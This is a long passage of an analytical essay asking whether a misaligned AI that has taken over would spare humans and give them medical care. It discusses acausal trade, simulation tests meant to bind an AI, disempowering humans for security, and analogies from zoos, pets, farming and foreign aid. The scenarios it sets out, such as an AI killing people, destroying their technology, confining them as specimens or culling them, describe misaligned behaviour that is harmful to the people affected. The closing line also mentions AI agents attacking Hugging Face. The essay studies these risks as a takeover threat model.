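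The arrangement works rather like insurance, with successful branches paying for failed ones. In one example from Soares's debate with other researchers, civilisations spend a millionth of their resources on such deals. If only one in a thousand succeeds, and AIs charge a thousand times the basic price to cover the difficulties, the payment still amounts to a trillionth of what the AI in a failed branch controls.

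A trillionth would be plenty for medicine but perhaps too little for survival, since it would make up for less than two days' delay to the AI's expansion. The AI might therefore preserve people only as uploads, unless the payer offered more.

One of Soares's objections is that success or failure is probably settled by now in almost every branch. If winning from here would take 75 lucky coin flips in a row, the successful branches would be so rare that all their matter together would hardly buy one star for the failed ones. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) replies that the payers could come from branches that separated 200 years ago, when the outcome was still open, rather than from ones that split off today.

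Soares also expects successful humans to spend their resources on better things. Matolcsi finds this baffling, because many people would happily give up a few spare planets to save a world full of people, and he intends to do so himself if he can.

In the same debate, Soares argues that even if aliens joined the insurance scheme, they might not know how to buy a good life for people. For instance, they might pay for every human to have freedom and a budget of wishes, which many humans might not survive. Successful humans would be much better customers because they would know what cancer and old age are like and could ask specifically for treatment.

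### An AI that suspects a test

Matolcsi thinks the idea, which goes back at least to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, is easier to follow as a test. People in a successful future could run many simulations of worlds that are about to build powerful AI, realistic enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over. If the AI spares the people in its simulation, the simulators would reward it with ten planets in the real universe. If it harms them, the most it could expect is a computer to run on.

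A misaligned AI that takes over the real world can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations. If half of all civilisations lose control and each of the others runs two simulations, there are two simulated takeovers for every real one. An AI that knew nothing else should then conclude that there is a two-in-three chance it is being tested.

To pass the test, the AI must rewrite itself so that it will leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years, and do so before it is clever enough to find out whether the world is real. It remains bound by this commitment even if the world turns out to be real. Matolcsi says the AI risks one planet to gain ten. On those terms, an AI that only wanted as many planets as possible should take the deal if it thought the chance of a test was more than 1 in 11.

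One planet is far too small a reward, though. Greenblatt guesses that leaving Earth intact would delay the AI's expansion by less than three years and probably less than one. A patient AI could lose around 200 billion stars by waiting a year, and even ten planets wouldn't come close to making up for that. An AI that thought there was a 50% chance it was being tested would need a reward of at least 200 billion stars, about one five-billionth of the stars it might otherwise reach. Matolcsi suggests that successful humans might spend a billionth of their resources on these rewards, which would be enough for about five AIs at that rate.

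His offer is unusually specific about what the AI would have to do. He would give it ten planets for leaving people alone, with a deduction for everyone it killed, or two for sparing only a small free population or keeping everyone as uploads. He would add ten more if the AI improved life on Earth in ways that he later approved of and the inhabitants didn't much mind.

Medicine would fall under the bonus, which is the last ten planets. An AI could earn the basic reward without curing anyone, although it would have to let people work on cures themselves. The bonus should be easy to earn. Giving everyone 10 kilowatts takes about one two-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so if a planet is worth the sunlight it receives, a 1 in 20,000 chance of ten extra planets would cover the energy. Matolcsi says he would be conservative about improvements and defer largely to what people in 2024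 would have approved of, which clearly includes curing cancer but less clearly includes letting everyone live for centuries.

Survivors could still miss out on medical care because of timing. A treatment for ageing might take years to develop, and by then the AI could be fairly sure that it was not being tested. If it had promised only not to harm people, it could abandon the research without breaking its word. Survivors would need it to promise medical care as well, in the first days after the takeover.

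Tests in which simulators reward the AIs that pass could influence a wider range of AIs than other acausal deals. A contributor to *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* notes that they work even on an AI that considers only the effects of its own actions, because passing would cause the reward.

Soares doubts that an AI would be fooled. He sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans. He also argues that simulators couldn't know which AIs and histories really occurred, so they would have to spread their simulations over an astronomical number of possibilities. Any given AI would then conclude that it was far more likely to be real than simulated. Matolcsi replies that a young AI can't tell which details of its world are typical of simulations, so those details shouldn't change its estimate. If Soares is right, an AI confident that it was real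 would ignore the test and might provide neither safety nor medicine.

### What odds do people give?

Estimates of how likely outsiders would be to pay differ widely. Greenblatt thinks trade is more than 50% likely to give an AI a reason to keep people alive. The sceptical reader of his Redwood Research notes gives a 1% chance to deals with humans in other branches and 5–10% to deals with aliens, whether or not the AI ever meets them. Another participant in the debate with Soares guesses 30% for some kind of insurance deal, assuming that nothing requiring fewer resources has already saved people.

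These are all odds of survival, and nobody has estimated how many payers would want people to flourish. If half of them did, Greenblatt's figure would imply at least a 25% chance that someone would pay for medicine, and the sceptical reader's figure about 3–5%. If nearly all of them wanted only records, today's patients would have almost no hope of treatment from this source, even on Greenblatt's figure.

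## Why might it withhold medicine that costs it almost nothing?

An AI could keep people alive, because it wants to or because another party gives it something in return, and still refuse to treat them. Treatment would take negligible energy, but people who live longer have more time to plot against the AI or have children. Treatment may also change them so much that they no longer resemble the humans the AI wanted to keep.

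Few writers directly discuss an AI withholding medicine from people it has spared. Most of the reasons come from arguments about whether an AI would kill people, or from proposals for how a safe AI should behave, and the medical consequences are mostly inferences from that work.

### Would healthy people be a threat?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives people's ability to build a rival AI as a reason for an AI to kill them. An AI that wanted to spare them might keep them weak instead.

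One reader of his post thinks the AI would find it easier to destroy all human technology than to kill everyone, because eight billion "cavemen" couldn't build a rival any time soon. The reader admits that this might be just as bad for most people, who depend on global supply chains. Few precautions would be worse for patients, because the AI would destroy hospitals and drug factories along with the computers.

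Refusing to treat ageing would protect the AI much less. Someone who lived for centuries could spend decades studying the AI's weaknesses, and a resistance movement wouldn't lose its leaders to old age. But most of the people capable of building a rival AI are already healthy, and leaving older people frail wouldn't make them less dangerous. Treatment might even make people less of a threat. Someone who expects to live another 1,400 years has a lot to lose in a failed revolt, especially if the AI has to renew the treatment every ten years.

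An AI worried about rivals has a good reason to restrict medical research but little reason to restrict most finished treatments, because laboratories and computers are more dangerous than the medicines they produce. Computers powerful enough to simulate human cells might also be able to train an AI, whereas a patient can take a pill without learning how to make it. Any treatment that made people much smarter might be an exception.

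*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises a similar arrangement from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which a "gatekeeper" superintelligence interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone building another one. People have plenty of robot helpers that are slightly less intelligent than they are, but technological progress is "forever stymied". Tegmark's gatekeeper does what its creators wanted, but a misaligned AI with the same policy could leave survivors with whatever medicine they had when it took over, unless it did the research for them.

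Nesov replies in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that an AI with a large enough advantage would need few resources to keep people both safe and well. Christiano made a similar claim in his reply to Soares. He wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humanity. An AI that secure could let people run laboratories under supervision.

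Another reader of Soares's post doubts that a human-built rival would matter, because a superintelligence could build far better successors than people could and should worry more about whether its own successors will share its goals. When someone objected that it could have both problems, the reader answered that people's AIs would pose a threat only if progress stalled a little above the human level, because otherwise the first superintelligence would be too far ahead to catch.

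Nesov uses "harmless" to mean only that people couldn't damage anything. He suggests that they might have no direct contact with the physical world, and says this wouldn't require changing how they think. They might live as uploads in a simulated world, where nobody would fall ill unless the AI allowed it. But by Greenblatt's definition, uploading would count as death for people who would reject it on reflection.

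The security argument is much more persuasive if the AI's lead is small. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt points out that a takeover might not give AIs total dominance, in which case killing most people might improve their chances of keeping power. Nesov imagines AIs that hold back superintelligence for decades, and their lead would also be small. They would have good reason to fear people with computers, since one reckless project could create a superintelligence. They might keep human laboratories closed for those decades, while most of today's adults grew old. But these AIs could do the science themselves and still share the results.

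### Long lives on a fixed allotment

An AI might withhold medicine to save space. Nesov doesn't say this, but he expects people to receive a fixed allotment, and people who kept having children and never grew old would eventually fill it. An AI that refused to enlarge the allotment would then have to limit births or lifespans.

An allotment for eight billion people would allow 100 million births a year if people lived to 80, but only about 5.7 million, or 4% of today's number, if they lived for 1,400 years. Each couple could still have two children, but most people would rarely see a child.

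An AI that cared about the people already alive would limit births. If it cared more about the species, it might prefer a steady supply of new people and let older people die. An AI that cared about people's wishes would have a harder choice, because many people want both children and long lives. It could offer treatment for ageing to anyone who agreed to have no more than two children, and leave everyone else to age normally.

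*Living with AGI*, a forum post, describes people surviving as "tightly managed pets or biological insurance". In a later discussion of harsher controls, its author conceded to a critic that stopping reproduction completely might create more problems than it solved. But if people stopped ageing, they would take a long time to die out even under a complete ban on reproduction. At the accident rate behind Bostrom's 1,400-year figure, half the population would still be alive after nearly 1,000 years.

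The best reply to the population argument, as it applies to people alive today, is that the shortage would arrive slowly. An AI could treat everyone now and restrict births a century later, since if it could stop ageing, it could surely provide contraception. It would gain little by letting a 70-year-old die in the first decade, unless it had moved people into shelters with a fixed number of places, where an older person kept alive would take a place that a baby could have had.

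If places were scarce, the AI might also choose who deserved them. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, imagines an advanced AI creating a "Garden of Eden" for all humans, or at least all "good" ones. He also thinks a more sentient being would probably judge people individually instead of condemning humanity as a whole. Such an AI might treat a kind patient but refuse a cruel one, though nobody knows what it would consider good.

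### Humans as specimens

Van Belle suggests that an AI might preserve humans as insurance. It might be unable to reproduce some human experiences without a biological body, and so be reluctant to lose the only creatures that have them. He has "high" confidence in this principle, but says no empirical evidence supports any of the principles on his list.

This motive could lead to good medicine or none, depending on what the AI wanted to preserve. Van Belle thinks it might value things like enjoying a meal and having one's heart broken, which a healthy person can do at least as well as a sick one. But if the AI wanted to preserve human life exactly as it was in the 2020s, it might want people to keep growing old and burying their parents.

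An AI that wanted to keep particular people unchanged would have to stop them ageing. An AI trying to preserve humans would let them age only if it wanted to preserve something larger, such as the species or a way of life, in which each person is replaceable. Such an AI might cure an epidemic that threatened the whole population but leave one person's cancer untreated.

An AI might preserve people only as records, which would need no medical care. In If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI interested in its own history might preserve people's brains "in amber" or store the arrangement of their atoms in a file, and might occasionally run emulations of them in a controlled setting. They doubt it would keep living people because it found them interesting, since it could use the same matter to build more interesting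 minds. They also consider every survival scenario very unlikely, writing in If Anyone Builds It's *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that AI is "overwhelmingly more likely" to kill everyone.

An AI that kept humans as living specimens might still alter them to suit its other values. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* gives the example of a new breed of humans without music or loneliness. An AI willing to remove loneliness might remove ageing too. To preserve ageing, it would have to count ageing among the things worth keeping, which is a narrower motive than a general wish to preserve humans.

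An AI might withhold medicine because it wanted to see how human medicine developed on its own, and giving people a cure would spoil the experiment. Under the zoo hypothesis, which *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) credits to Ball (1973), aliens similarly avoid contact with people on purpose so that humanity can develop independently. The paper suggests that if people built an AI without outside help, its algorithms might be so unfamiliar that an alien AI would find them useful.

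After a takeover, it would be too late to run an uncontaminated experiment, because people would already know about the AI and might have learned much of their medicine from earlier models. The AI would also have to stop anyone else from helping. The paper calls this requirement the main weakness of the zoo hypothesis, since a single rogue species could ruin the plan. Similarly, if several AIs shared power, one of them might secretly give people a cure. The paper avoids this problem by supposing that the AIs have merged into one network with no rogues.

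An AI could also help without being noticed. In Tegmark's "protector god" scenario, as Conn summarises it, a superintelligence makes people happier while preserving their feeling of control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. Such an AI might nudge researchers towards an experiment that reveals a cure. They would believe they had discovered it themselves, and human culture would carry on much as before.

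### Would it help if people asked?

Some AIs might leave people alone out of respect, with no wish to keep them as they are. Such an AI wouldn't mind if people cured themselves of ageing, but it might not help them do it.

Safety researchers have studied a version of this restraint under the name "boundaries". *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes the researcher Andrew Critch's definition of a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions, such as the skin around a body, the fence around a yard or the border around a country. Researchers hope that making an AI respect boundaries would be easier than teaching it everything people value.

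*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, explains a proposal that uses this idea. It quotes the proposal's designer, known as Davidad, as saying that the approach probably couldn't prevent deaths from cancer. Cancer grows inside a person's boundary, so treating it would mean crossing that boundary. The AI could still prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, which come from outside.

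Davidad was describing a minimum standard of safety. *Safety First* gives his comparison with protecting someone's hearing, which you can do by keeping the sound below 80 decibels even if you know nothing about music. A misaligned AI that kept only this standard from its training would stop murders and quarantine new viruses, but do nothing about heart disease, dementia or ageing, which develop inside the body. Survivors would still die at about the ages people do now.

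A commenter on the compilation objected that surgeons routinely and rightly cross their patients' boundaries. The compiler replied that there is no conflict if the patient has consented, although consent doesn't excuse every violation. If the AI accepted that answer, a cancer patient could get treatment by asking for it.

Consent would permit the AI to help but wouldn't give it a reason to. The critic also imagined an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive, so that everyone dies without the AI touching anyone. The compiler suggested that this would break the AI's promise to support people, which is a kind of theft. That argument requires the AI to have made a promise, and an AI that seized power by force might never have made one.

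*Godseed* (2014) raises a similar problem with giving an AI a "prime directive" never to interfere with other intelligent agents. An AI with no other constraint would be "quite embarrassed in company", so the paper proposes adding social instincts, such as attachment to a human role model or a desire for recognition as a member of society. An AI with such instincts would be much more likely to answer a sick person's request.

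Another proposal, in *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), is that developers instil a worldview called "Simulation Theology" in an AI. The AI would offer help and information but never override a competent person's informed refusal, even of life-saving treatment. In an emergency it would act before asking, because a patient can refuse further help later only if she survives. If a 90-year-old collapsed, it would revive her and then ask whether she wanted to be young again.

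Even an AI that answered requests would have to decide whose requests counted. Critch's examples of boundaries include both skin and national borders. An AI that gave priority to the body's boundary could cure anyone who asked, but one that gave priority to national borders might wait for a government's permission. Patients would then go on ageing if their government banned life extension.

### Too busy to help

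Some AIs might have no objection to treating people but put it off, and even a short delay would matter enormously to the old and sick.

A misaligned AI might withhold medicine because it is impatient. In his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt argues that very impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because much of what they wanted might have lost its value by the time they won, and they would be more willing to accept a deal that rewarded them sooner. If he is right, impatience should be less common among AIs that take over than among misaligned AIs in general. It could still be a problem if a takeover were quick and easy.

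A human ruler might neglect hospitals for lack of time. An AI can copy itself to do more work, and Nesov expects even the first human-level AIs to do this easily. Early on, though, it would be short of computing power, and any chip running an AI doctor couldn't be used to design factories. That shortage should ease as the AI built more chips, and medicine would take up a shrinking share of them.

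Competition is a harder reason to dismiss, since an AI that slowed down to help people could fall behind one that didn't. Greenblatt notes that if even some of the AIs want rapid industrial expansion, it will happen unless the others make a deal with them or fight them. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. Another participant thinks several competing groups are plausible, though no more than 80% likely, and expects them to make peace eventually.

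The same participant expects AI to go from human-level to superintelligent in less than six months, and to develop something like nanotechnology in closer to one year than ten. If the AIs competed for one year before turning to medicine, about 62 million people in a population of eight billion would die of ordinary causes. This optimistically assumes that nobody died in the fighting and that hospitals kept working as they do now.

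Peace between the AIs might not help either. One reader warns that the AIs could divide up the universe and forget to include humanity in the negotiations. People would then get medicine only if at least one AI was willing to provide it from its own share.

An AI that was too busy to cure the dying could freeze them and try to revive and cure them later. In a discussion of this practice, known as cryonics, Nesov argues that a superintelligence might be able to reconstruct a person's mind from a badly damaged frozen brain. The storage vessels lose only about 1% of their liquid nitrogen a day and would need topping up every few days or perhaps every couple of weeks. A reader replies that nobody can yet revive a frozen mouse, and that a mind rebuilt this way might be more like a twin with the same memories. Anyone who agrees would regard a long delay in treatment as fatal, even for people who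 were frozen.

### Which reasons would stop treatment altogether?

Some of these motives would leave patients without medicine, while others would affect only where it came from or when it arrived. The table below sorts them by their likely effects if each were the AI's only reason for withholding help.

| Effect | Reason | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks all medicine | Keeping people only as records | Restoring them to life |
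| Blocks all medicine | Keeping human culture undisturbed, if that includes human research | Secret help, or a rogue AI |
| Blocks all medicine | Destroying human technology for security | The AI providing its own clinics |
| Blocks treatment for ageing | Saving space for new generations | Limits on births, or a larger allotment |
| Blocks only human research | Fear of a rival AI | A lead large enough to make supervision easy |
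| Blocks only the AI's help | Respect for people's boundaries | A request, if the AI also cares about the answer |
| Delays help | Impatience or a shortage of computing power | Industrial growth |
| Delays help | Competition between AIs | A settlement that includes people |

An AI would need quite specific motives to withhold all medicine from people it keeps alive. It would have to value an untouched culture more than the people in it, or fear them so much that it destroyed their technology and gave them nothing in return. Fear of a rival AI seems more likely, because it could arise from almost any goal, but an AI with that fear could still hand out finished cures.

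Combinations of motives are more dangerous than single ones. An AI that feared a rival might close the laboratories, and if it also thought that people should solve their own problems, it wouldn't share what it knew. Survivors would then be stuck with the medicine they had at the takeover, though neither motive alone would have had this result.

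## What do human dealings with animals and weaker peoples suggest?

Nobody has seen how a superintelligence treats people, so optimists and pessimists both argue from how people treat those they have power over. In the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, one reader points to indigenous peoples and to the species humans have let die out, and asks why an AI trained on human writing would do any better. Another answers that people make some effort to preserve endangered species and historic objects they no longer need, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would keep humanity alive. The first reader agrees but adds that "we don't get to choose what existence means".

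That last point matters a great deal to anyone who is ill. Large numbers of dogs and deer live alongside humans, but of the two, only dogs are given heart surgery.

### Zoo animals

If an AI moved people into shelters while it industrialised Earth, they would live somewhat like zoo animals, which get regular food, protection from predators and veterinary care. *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* (Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues, 2016) compared death records from zoos and the wild for 59 mammal species. It measured longevity as the age by which 90% of the animals that reached their first birthday had died. Longevity was higher in zoos for 84% of species, including every carnivore. In about 73% of species, the risk of death also rose more slowly with age in zoos.

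Short-lived animals that breed quickly gained the most from living in zoos, because predators, disease and fights with their own kind kill so many of them in the wild. Long-lived animals that breed slowly gained less, and some did worse. Female Asian and African elephants, for example, live longer in the wild than in zoos.

Humans live long and breed slowly, and most already have food and shelter. By analogy with captive animals, safe captivity alone would add little to their lifespans, and could shorten them if the AI got the conditions wrong. A large gain would have to come from better medicine.

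The figures for long-lived species are also out of date. To avoid distorting death rates, the researchers used only groups of animals born long enough ago for nearly all to have died, so the results mostly reflect how zoos kept elephants and similar animals decades ago. More recent records show better survival among marine mammals. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances* (Tidière, Colchero and colleagues, 2023) covers 8,864 harbour seals, California sea lions, polar bears and bottlenose dolphins that lived in zoos between 1829 and 2020. Before 1990, between 22% and 51% died in their first year, depending on species and sex. By 2005–2020, between 8% and 26% did. Animals that reach the age of one in zoos can now expect to live 1.65 to 3.55 times as long as those in the wild. Many of the paper's authors work for zoos or aquariums, which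 is a possible source of bias, but the improvement is large.

Zoos always wanted their seals to live, but they took decades to learn how to keep them alive. A superintelligence would learn much faster, though the first people in its care might do worse than later ones.

Unlike most zoo animals, survivors would also have known another life. *Differences in age-specific mortality between wild-caught and captive-born Asian elephants* (Lahdenperä, Mar and colleagues, 2018) examined records of 5,150 elephants in Myanmar's timber camps. Elephants captured from the wild died at higher rates than those born in captivity, and the difference lasted for several years. Capture harmed older elephants more than young ones. An AI could explain to people why it was moving them, which nobody can do for an elephant, but an 80-year-old might still cope badly with losing her home and everything familiar.

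Good care in a zoo can also end abruptly. In 2014, Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe, because Europe's zoos already had enough giraffes with his genes. *Individuals Matter* cites a report in *Le Monde* that European zoos kill 3,000 to 5,000 animals a year to manage their populations. The European zoo association says its members must look after individual animals but may put the needs of the whole population first under certain conditions. An AI with the same priorities might give a woman excellent care for years and then kill her to make room for somebody else.

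### Pets

Dogs are the most hopeful case. *Get a longer little doggy* (Lowe, 2026) reports that studies in several countries have found that dogs generally live longer than they did in earlier decades. Lowe, a veterinary nurse, credits better veterinary medicine, food, parasite control and vaccination.

Some companies and researchers now want to slow ageing in dogs. Loyal, a San Francisco company, is the furthest along with LOY-002, a daily pill for older dogs. By January 2026 the FDA had accepted the company's evidence that the drug is safe and can reasonably be expected to work, according to Loyal (2026). Only a manufacturing review remained, and Audacy's *Daily pill could add healthy years to senior dogs lives* gave late 2026 as the earliest the pill could reach vets. The approval would be conditional, and Loyal finished enrolling the 1,300 dogs in its main trial only in July 2025, too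 recently for the trial to show how much life the pill adds.

Loyal's drug for large dog breeds, LOY-003, was still in early development in November 2026, according to *Argenta und Loyal geben Partnerschaft zur Weiterentwicklung von LOY-003 bekannt* (2026). Another trial is testing rapamycin, which doctors already give to people after organ transplants. *Why canine healthspan matters more than lifespan* (Nagy, 2026) reports that the trial has randomly assigned 158 dogs to treatment groups.

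If the FDA approves LOY-002, a drug for dogs, it will be the first drug the agency has approved to extend lifespan in any species. Humans, the more powerful species, are trying to help a weaker one live longer than it naturally would, mostly because people are fond of their dogs. This is the closest precedent for an AI treating human ageing.

But people's fondness for dogs is narrow. Owners pay for their own dogs' treatment, while many strays and village dogs never see a vet. Owners also decide when a sick dog should die.

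Dogs also illustrate Soares's worry that a powerful being would alter the creatures it likes. Breeders have given pugs and French bulldogs such flat faces that many struggle to breathe. Some owners pay for surgery to open the airway, so these dogs get medical care for a problem that people created by breeding them for their looks. An AI that found certain human traits appealing could similarly exaggerate those traits until they harmed people, and then treat the harm.

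### Wild animals in reserves

Park managers usually protect a population but don't intervene to save individual animals. In the winter of 1981–82, an eye infection spread through the bighorn sheep of Yellowstone National Park and blinded many of them. The park chose not to treat it because the disease was natural. About 300 sheep died, more than half the herd, but the herd survived.

People rarely give wild animals medical care, but vets in central Africa dart individual mountain gorillas to remove poachers' snares or treat infections, partly because only about a thousand remain and each death is a noticeable loss. By the same logic, an AI that cared about the human species but not about individual people would have little reason to treat one patient among billions, but good reason to do so if the takeover had left only a few thousand people.

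When a protected herd grows too large, managers can cull it or use contraception. *Forecasting the Effects of Fertility Control on Overabundant Ungulates* compared ways to reduce the number of white-tailed deer in parks around Washington, DC. Culling would require killing about 3,500 does over five years at about $370 each, for a total of $1.3 million. Contraception would require treating 90% of does for several years in a row at about $750 per treatment, for a total of at least $9.7 million.

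Killing is becoming less acceptable despite the difference in price. *Wildlife fertility control* reports that many jurisdictions now restrict or ban lethal methods, partly because the public wants animals treated more humanely. Contraception can also improve the health of the animals already there, because fewer young compete for food. *Improving wild animal welfare through contraception* cites evidence of better body condition in horses, rabbits and deer, and better survival in some species.

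An AI with too many long-lived people to support would have the same two options, though contraception would be far easier, because people can take pills instead of being darted. Deer management is a mildly hopeful precedent for letting the old live and limiting births, but a poor one for medicine, because even managers who give does contraceptives seldom treat the animals' diseases.

### Farm animals

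Farmers slaughter most chickens raised for meat at about six weeks old, and most pigs at about six months. Chickens can live for more than five years and pigs for more than fifteen. Farmers give these animals medicine, including vaccines and antibiotics, because an animal that dies before slaughter earns them nothing. But they have no reason to treat the diseases of old age, because they slaughter the animals long before those diseases would develop.

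Useful animals can suffer even when people want them to live for decades. In *Taming age mortality in semi-captive Asian elephants* (2020), Crawley, Lahdenperä and colleagues used 43 years of records to track 1,947 calves in Myanmar's timber industry. The calves' risk of death rose by more than 50% at the age of four, when handlers begin taming them for work. Earlier studies of wild elephants found no such peak.

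Nesov replies that a superintelligence would have no such use for humans. He also argues that rulers treated conquered peoples and the lower classes of past societies badly because they could get something out of them. This is a persuasive argument against expecting a future of forced labour.

It is much less persuasive as an argument that people would be well cared for, since usefulness is also why farm pigs get antibiotics and wild boars don't. Hatcheries that supply egg farms kill billions of male chicks a year, usually within a day of hatching, because males don't lay eggs and these breeds grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Nesov could fairly answer that the chicks exist only because hens are useful, and that an AI wouldn't breed people it didn't want. But people already exist, and being useless won't protect them either if the AI doesn't care about them.

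Nesov partly acknowledges this. He writes that the species now in danger of extinction are hard to preserve for some reason. People may not know what they are doing to a species, may fail to agree on a plan to save it, or may not be willing to tolerate the damage it causes. None of these reasons involves exploiting the animals. He expects a superintelligence to have fewer of these difficulties. That makes accidental extinction less likely, but it does not give the AI a motive to provide humans with medical care.

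### Peoples who live in isolation

A few groups of people, most of them in the Amazon, avoid regular contact with the outside world. Since 1987, Brazil's policy has been to leave such groups alone unless they seek contact or face an emergency. India forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose inhabitants have often shot arrows at visitors.

Disease is the main reason for these policies. People who have never been exposed to influenza or measles have no immunity to them, and first contact has repeatedly killed a large part of a group within a few years. About half of the Nahua of Peru died after loggers made contact with them in 1984. Governments also accept that the groups want to be left alone, often with good reason, since some descend from people who fled massacres and slavery during the rubber boom.

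Leaving isolated groups alone means some people die of illnesses an outside doctor could easily cure. Officials accept those deaths because an epidemic would be worse, but they make exceptions. In 2014, members of an isolated group came out of the forest in the Brazilian state of Acre and caught influenza from the people they met, and the government sent a medical team to treat them. Health workers can also vaccinate neighbouring villages, which makes an outbreak less likely to reach the isolated group.

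The medical reason for isolation wouldn't apply to an AI, because a machine doesn't carry influenza. Respect for people's wishes might still apply, but unlike an Amazonian group that has never heard of antibiotics, survivors would know what medicine can do, and most would ask for it. An AI that followed Brazil's example would treat them once they asked, but one that copied only the rule against contact would not, even though the rule would have lost most of its purpose.

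Isolated peoples keep their land only while governments enforce its borders against loggers and miners, and they cannot appeal when enforcement lapses. Human survivors would similarly depend on whichever AI restrained the other AIs.

### Health aid and the cuts of 2025

Foreign aid is perhaps the most relevant case, because it involves cheap medicine, people who can ask for it, and donors who care about them somewhat. Rich countries gave 0.34% of their national income in aid of all kinds in 2024 and 0.26% in 2025, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). After adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, aid fell by 23.1%, the largest fall on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounted for three-quarters of the fall. It now gives the smallest share of its economy among the 34 members of the OECD's aid committee, according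 to the German broadcaster DW.

Some American dog owners pay about as much to repair a dog's torn knee ligament as the cheapest health programmes spend to save a person's life. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates that saving a life costs about $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with preventive malaria medicine, and $5,500 with mosquito nets.

Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year. Preventing all those deaths at $5,500 each would cost $3.3 billion, or about 0.005% of the donor countries' income. The real cost would be higher, because nets do not stop every infection and the last villages are the hardest to reach. Even so, people are dying of malaria whom donors could save for a tiny share of their income. This weakens the argument that an AI would provide medicine just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources.

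Early data on the cuts are more complete for funding than for deaths. In *The Lancet* in 2025, Cavalcanti and colleagues projected that the American cuts could cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including more than 4.5 million among children under five. Their model compares a world with the cuts to one where funding continues, so the number would be lower if other donors or the affected countries replaced some of the money. Nobody has counted deaths on that scale.

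Aid rose by 32.7% between 2019 and 2023, but by 2025 it had fallen below its 2019 level. The donors had not become poor; the OECD puts economic growth in 2025 at 1.7%. If an AI's concern for humans were as changeable, patients could lose a treatment they had come to depend on.

Aid also tends to follow donors' interests. Counting money from EU institutions, much of it in loans, Ukraine received $44.9 billion in 2025, while the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. Europeans have strong security reasons to support Ukraine, and survivors of a takeover would probably have nothing comparable to offer an AI.

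An AI could have far more to give than human donors do. If it controlled the Sun, it could give a share of its resources ten billion times smaller than the share donors gave in 2025 and still supply every person with 10 kilowatts. It also wouldn't need to persuade taxpayers who have bills of their own to pay. These are good reasons to expect more from an AI that cares about people as much as donors do, but they aren't evidence that an AI will care that much.

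### Which features seem to matter?

The cases differ in how much the powerful give up by helping, what use they have for the weak, whether they value the weak as individuals or as groups, and whether the weak can ask for help. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Who depends on the powerful | Cost of medical help | Usefulness | What the powerful value | Can they ask? | Medicine they get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
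| Zoo animals | Moderate | Attract visitors, preserve the species | Individuals, but the population can come first | No | Good, while the zoo wants to keep them |
| Pets | Often high | Company | The individual | No | The best that owners can afford |
| Wild animals in reserves | High for each animal | Tourism, healthy ecosystems | The population | No | Very little |
| Farm animals | Low | Food | The product | No | Enough to keep them productive |
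| Isolated peoples | Low, but contact is dangerous for them | None | The group and its wish to be left alone | Only by making contact | Usually none until contact |
| Patients who rely on aid | Very low | Usually little | People in general, most of them strangers | Yes | Cheap and effective, until donors withdraw it |
| Survivors of a takeover | Tiny for a superintelligence | Probably none | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |

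The cost of a treatment is a surprisingly poor predictor of who gets it. Pets get expensive operations, while some children don't get a $2 course of vitamin A. The most important factor seems to be whether someone with the means to help is attached to the particular patient. Being able to ask for help matters less than one might hope. Dogs get treatment without asking, and patients in poor countries could ask when the United States cut health aid in 2025, but they had no vote in American elections.

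Being useful to people has mixed effects on animals. People vaccinate farm animals because they are useful, and kill them young for the same reason. Dogs live comfortably because people want their company. An AI that enjoyed human company might look after people very well, but nothing in these cases suggests that an AI would enjoy it.

The six examples are a small sample, and they aren't independent, because humans are the powerful party in every one. At best they show how human motives work when one side has nearly all the power.

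### Would an AI share the sympathy behind the kinder cases?

The obvious objection to the hopeful examples is that they depend on feelings humans evolved to have. Human infants need years of care, and the instincts that lead people to provide it probably explain much of a puppy's appeal. Dogs also evolved for thousands of years alongside people who kept the friendlier ones. An AI has no such history with humans, and it might feel nothing for a sick child.

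Zoos suggest how much human kindness to animals depends on instinctive sympathy. *Towards a Futureproof Zoo* cites a 2011 finding that only 15% of the land vertebrates in captivity belonged to threatened species, and says zoos are very reluctant to give up popular animals that are in no danger. If even people who work in conservation feel more sympathy for charming animals than for those most in need, an AI without that instinct seems unlikely to develop sympathy by reasoning alone.

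Nesov answers that an AI may pick up some concern for others from human writing without having evolved any. The reader who brought up the treatment of indigenous peoples is unconvinced, because the humans who produced that writing have a bad record. A model could learn from it that powerful beings look after the weaker ones they favour and eat the others.

Nesov's side has some merit, since people write down their ideals as well as what they do. Millions of families who eat bacon have read *Charlotte's Web* to their children and hoped that the pig would live. A model that learned mainly from what people say they admire could turn out kinder to weaker beings than people are. But developers also train their models to complete tasks, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so even though their training data presumably included the same children's books.

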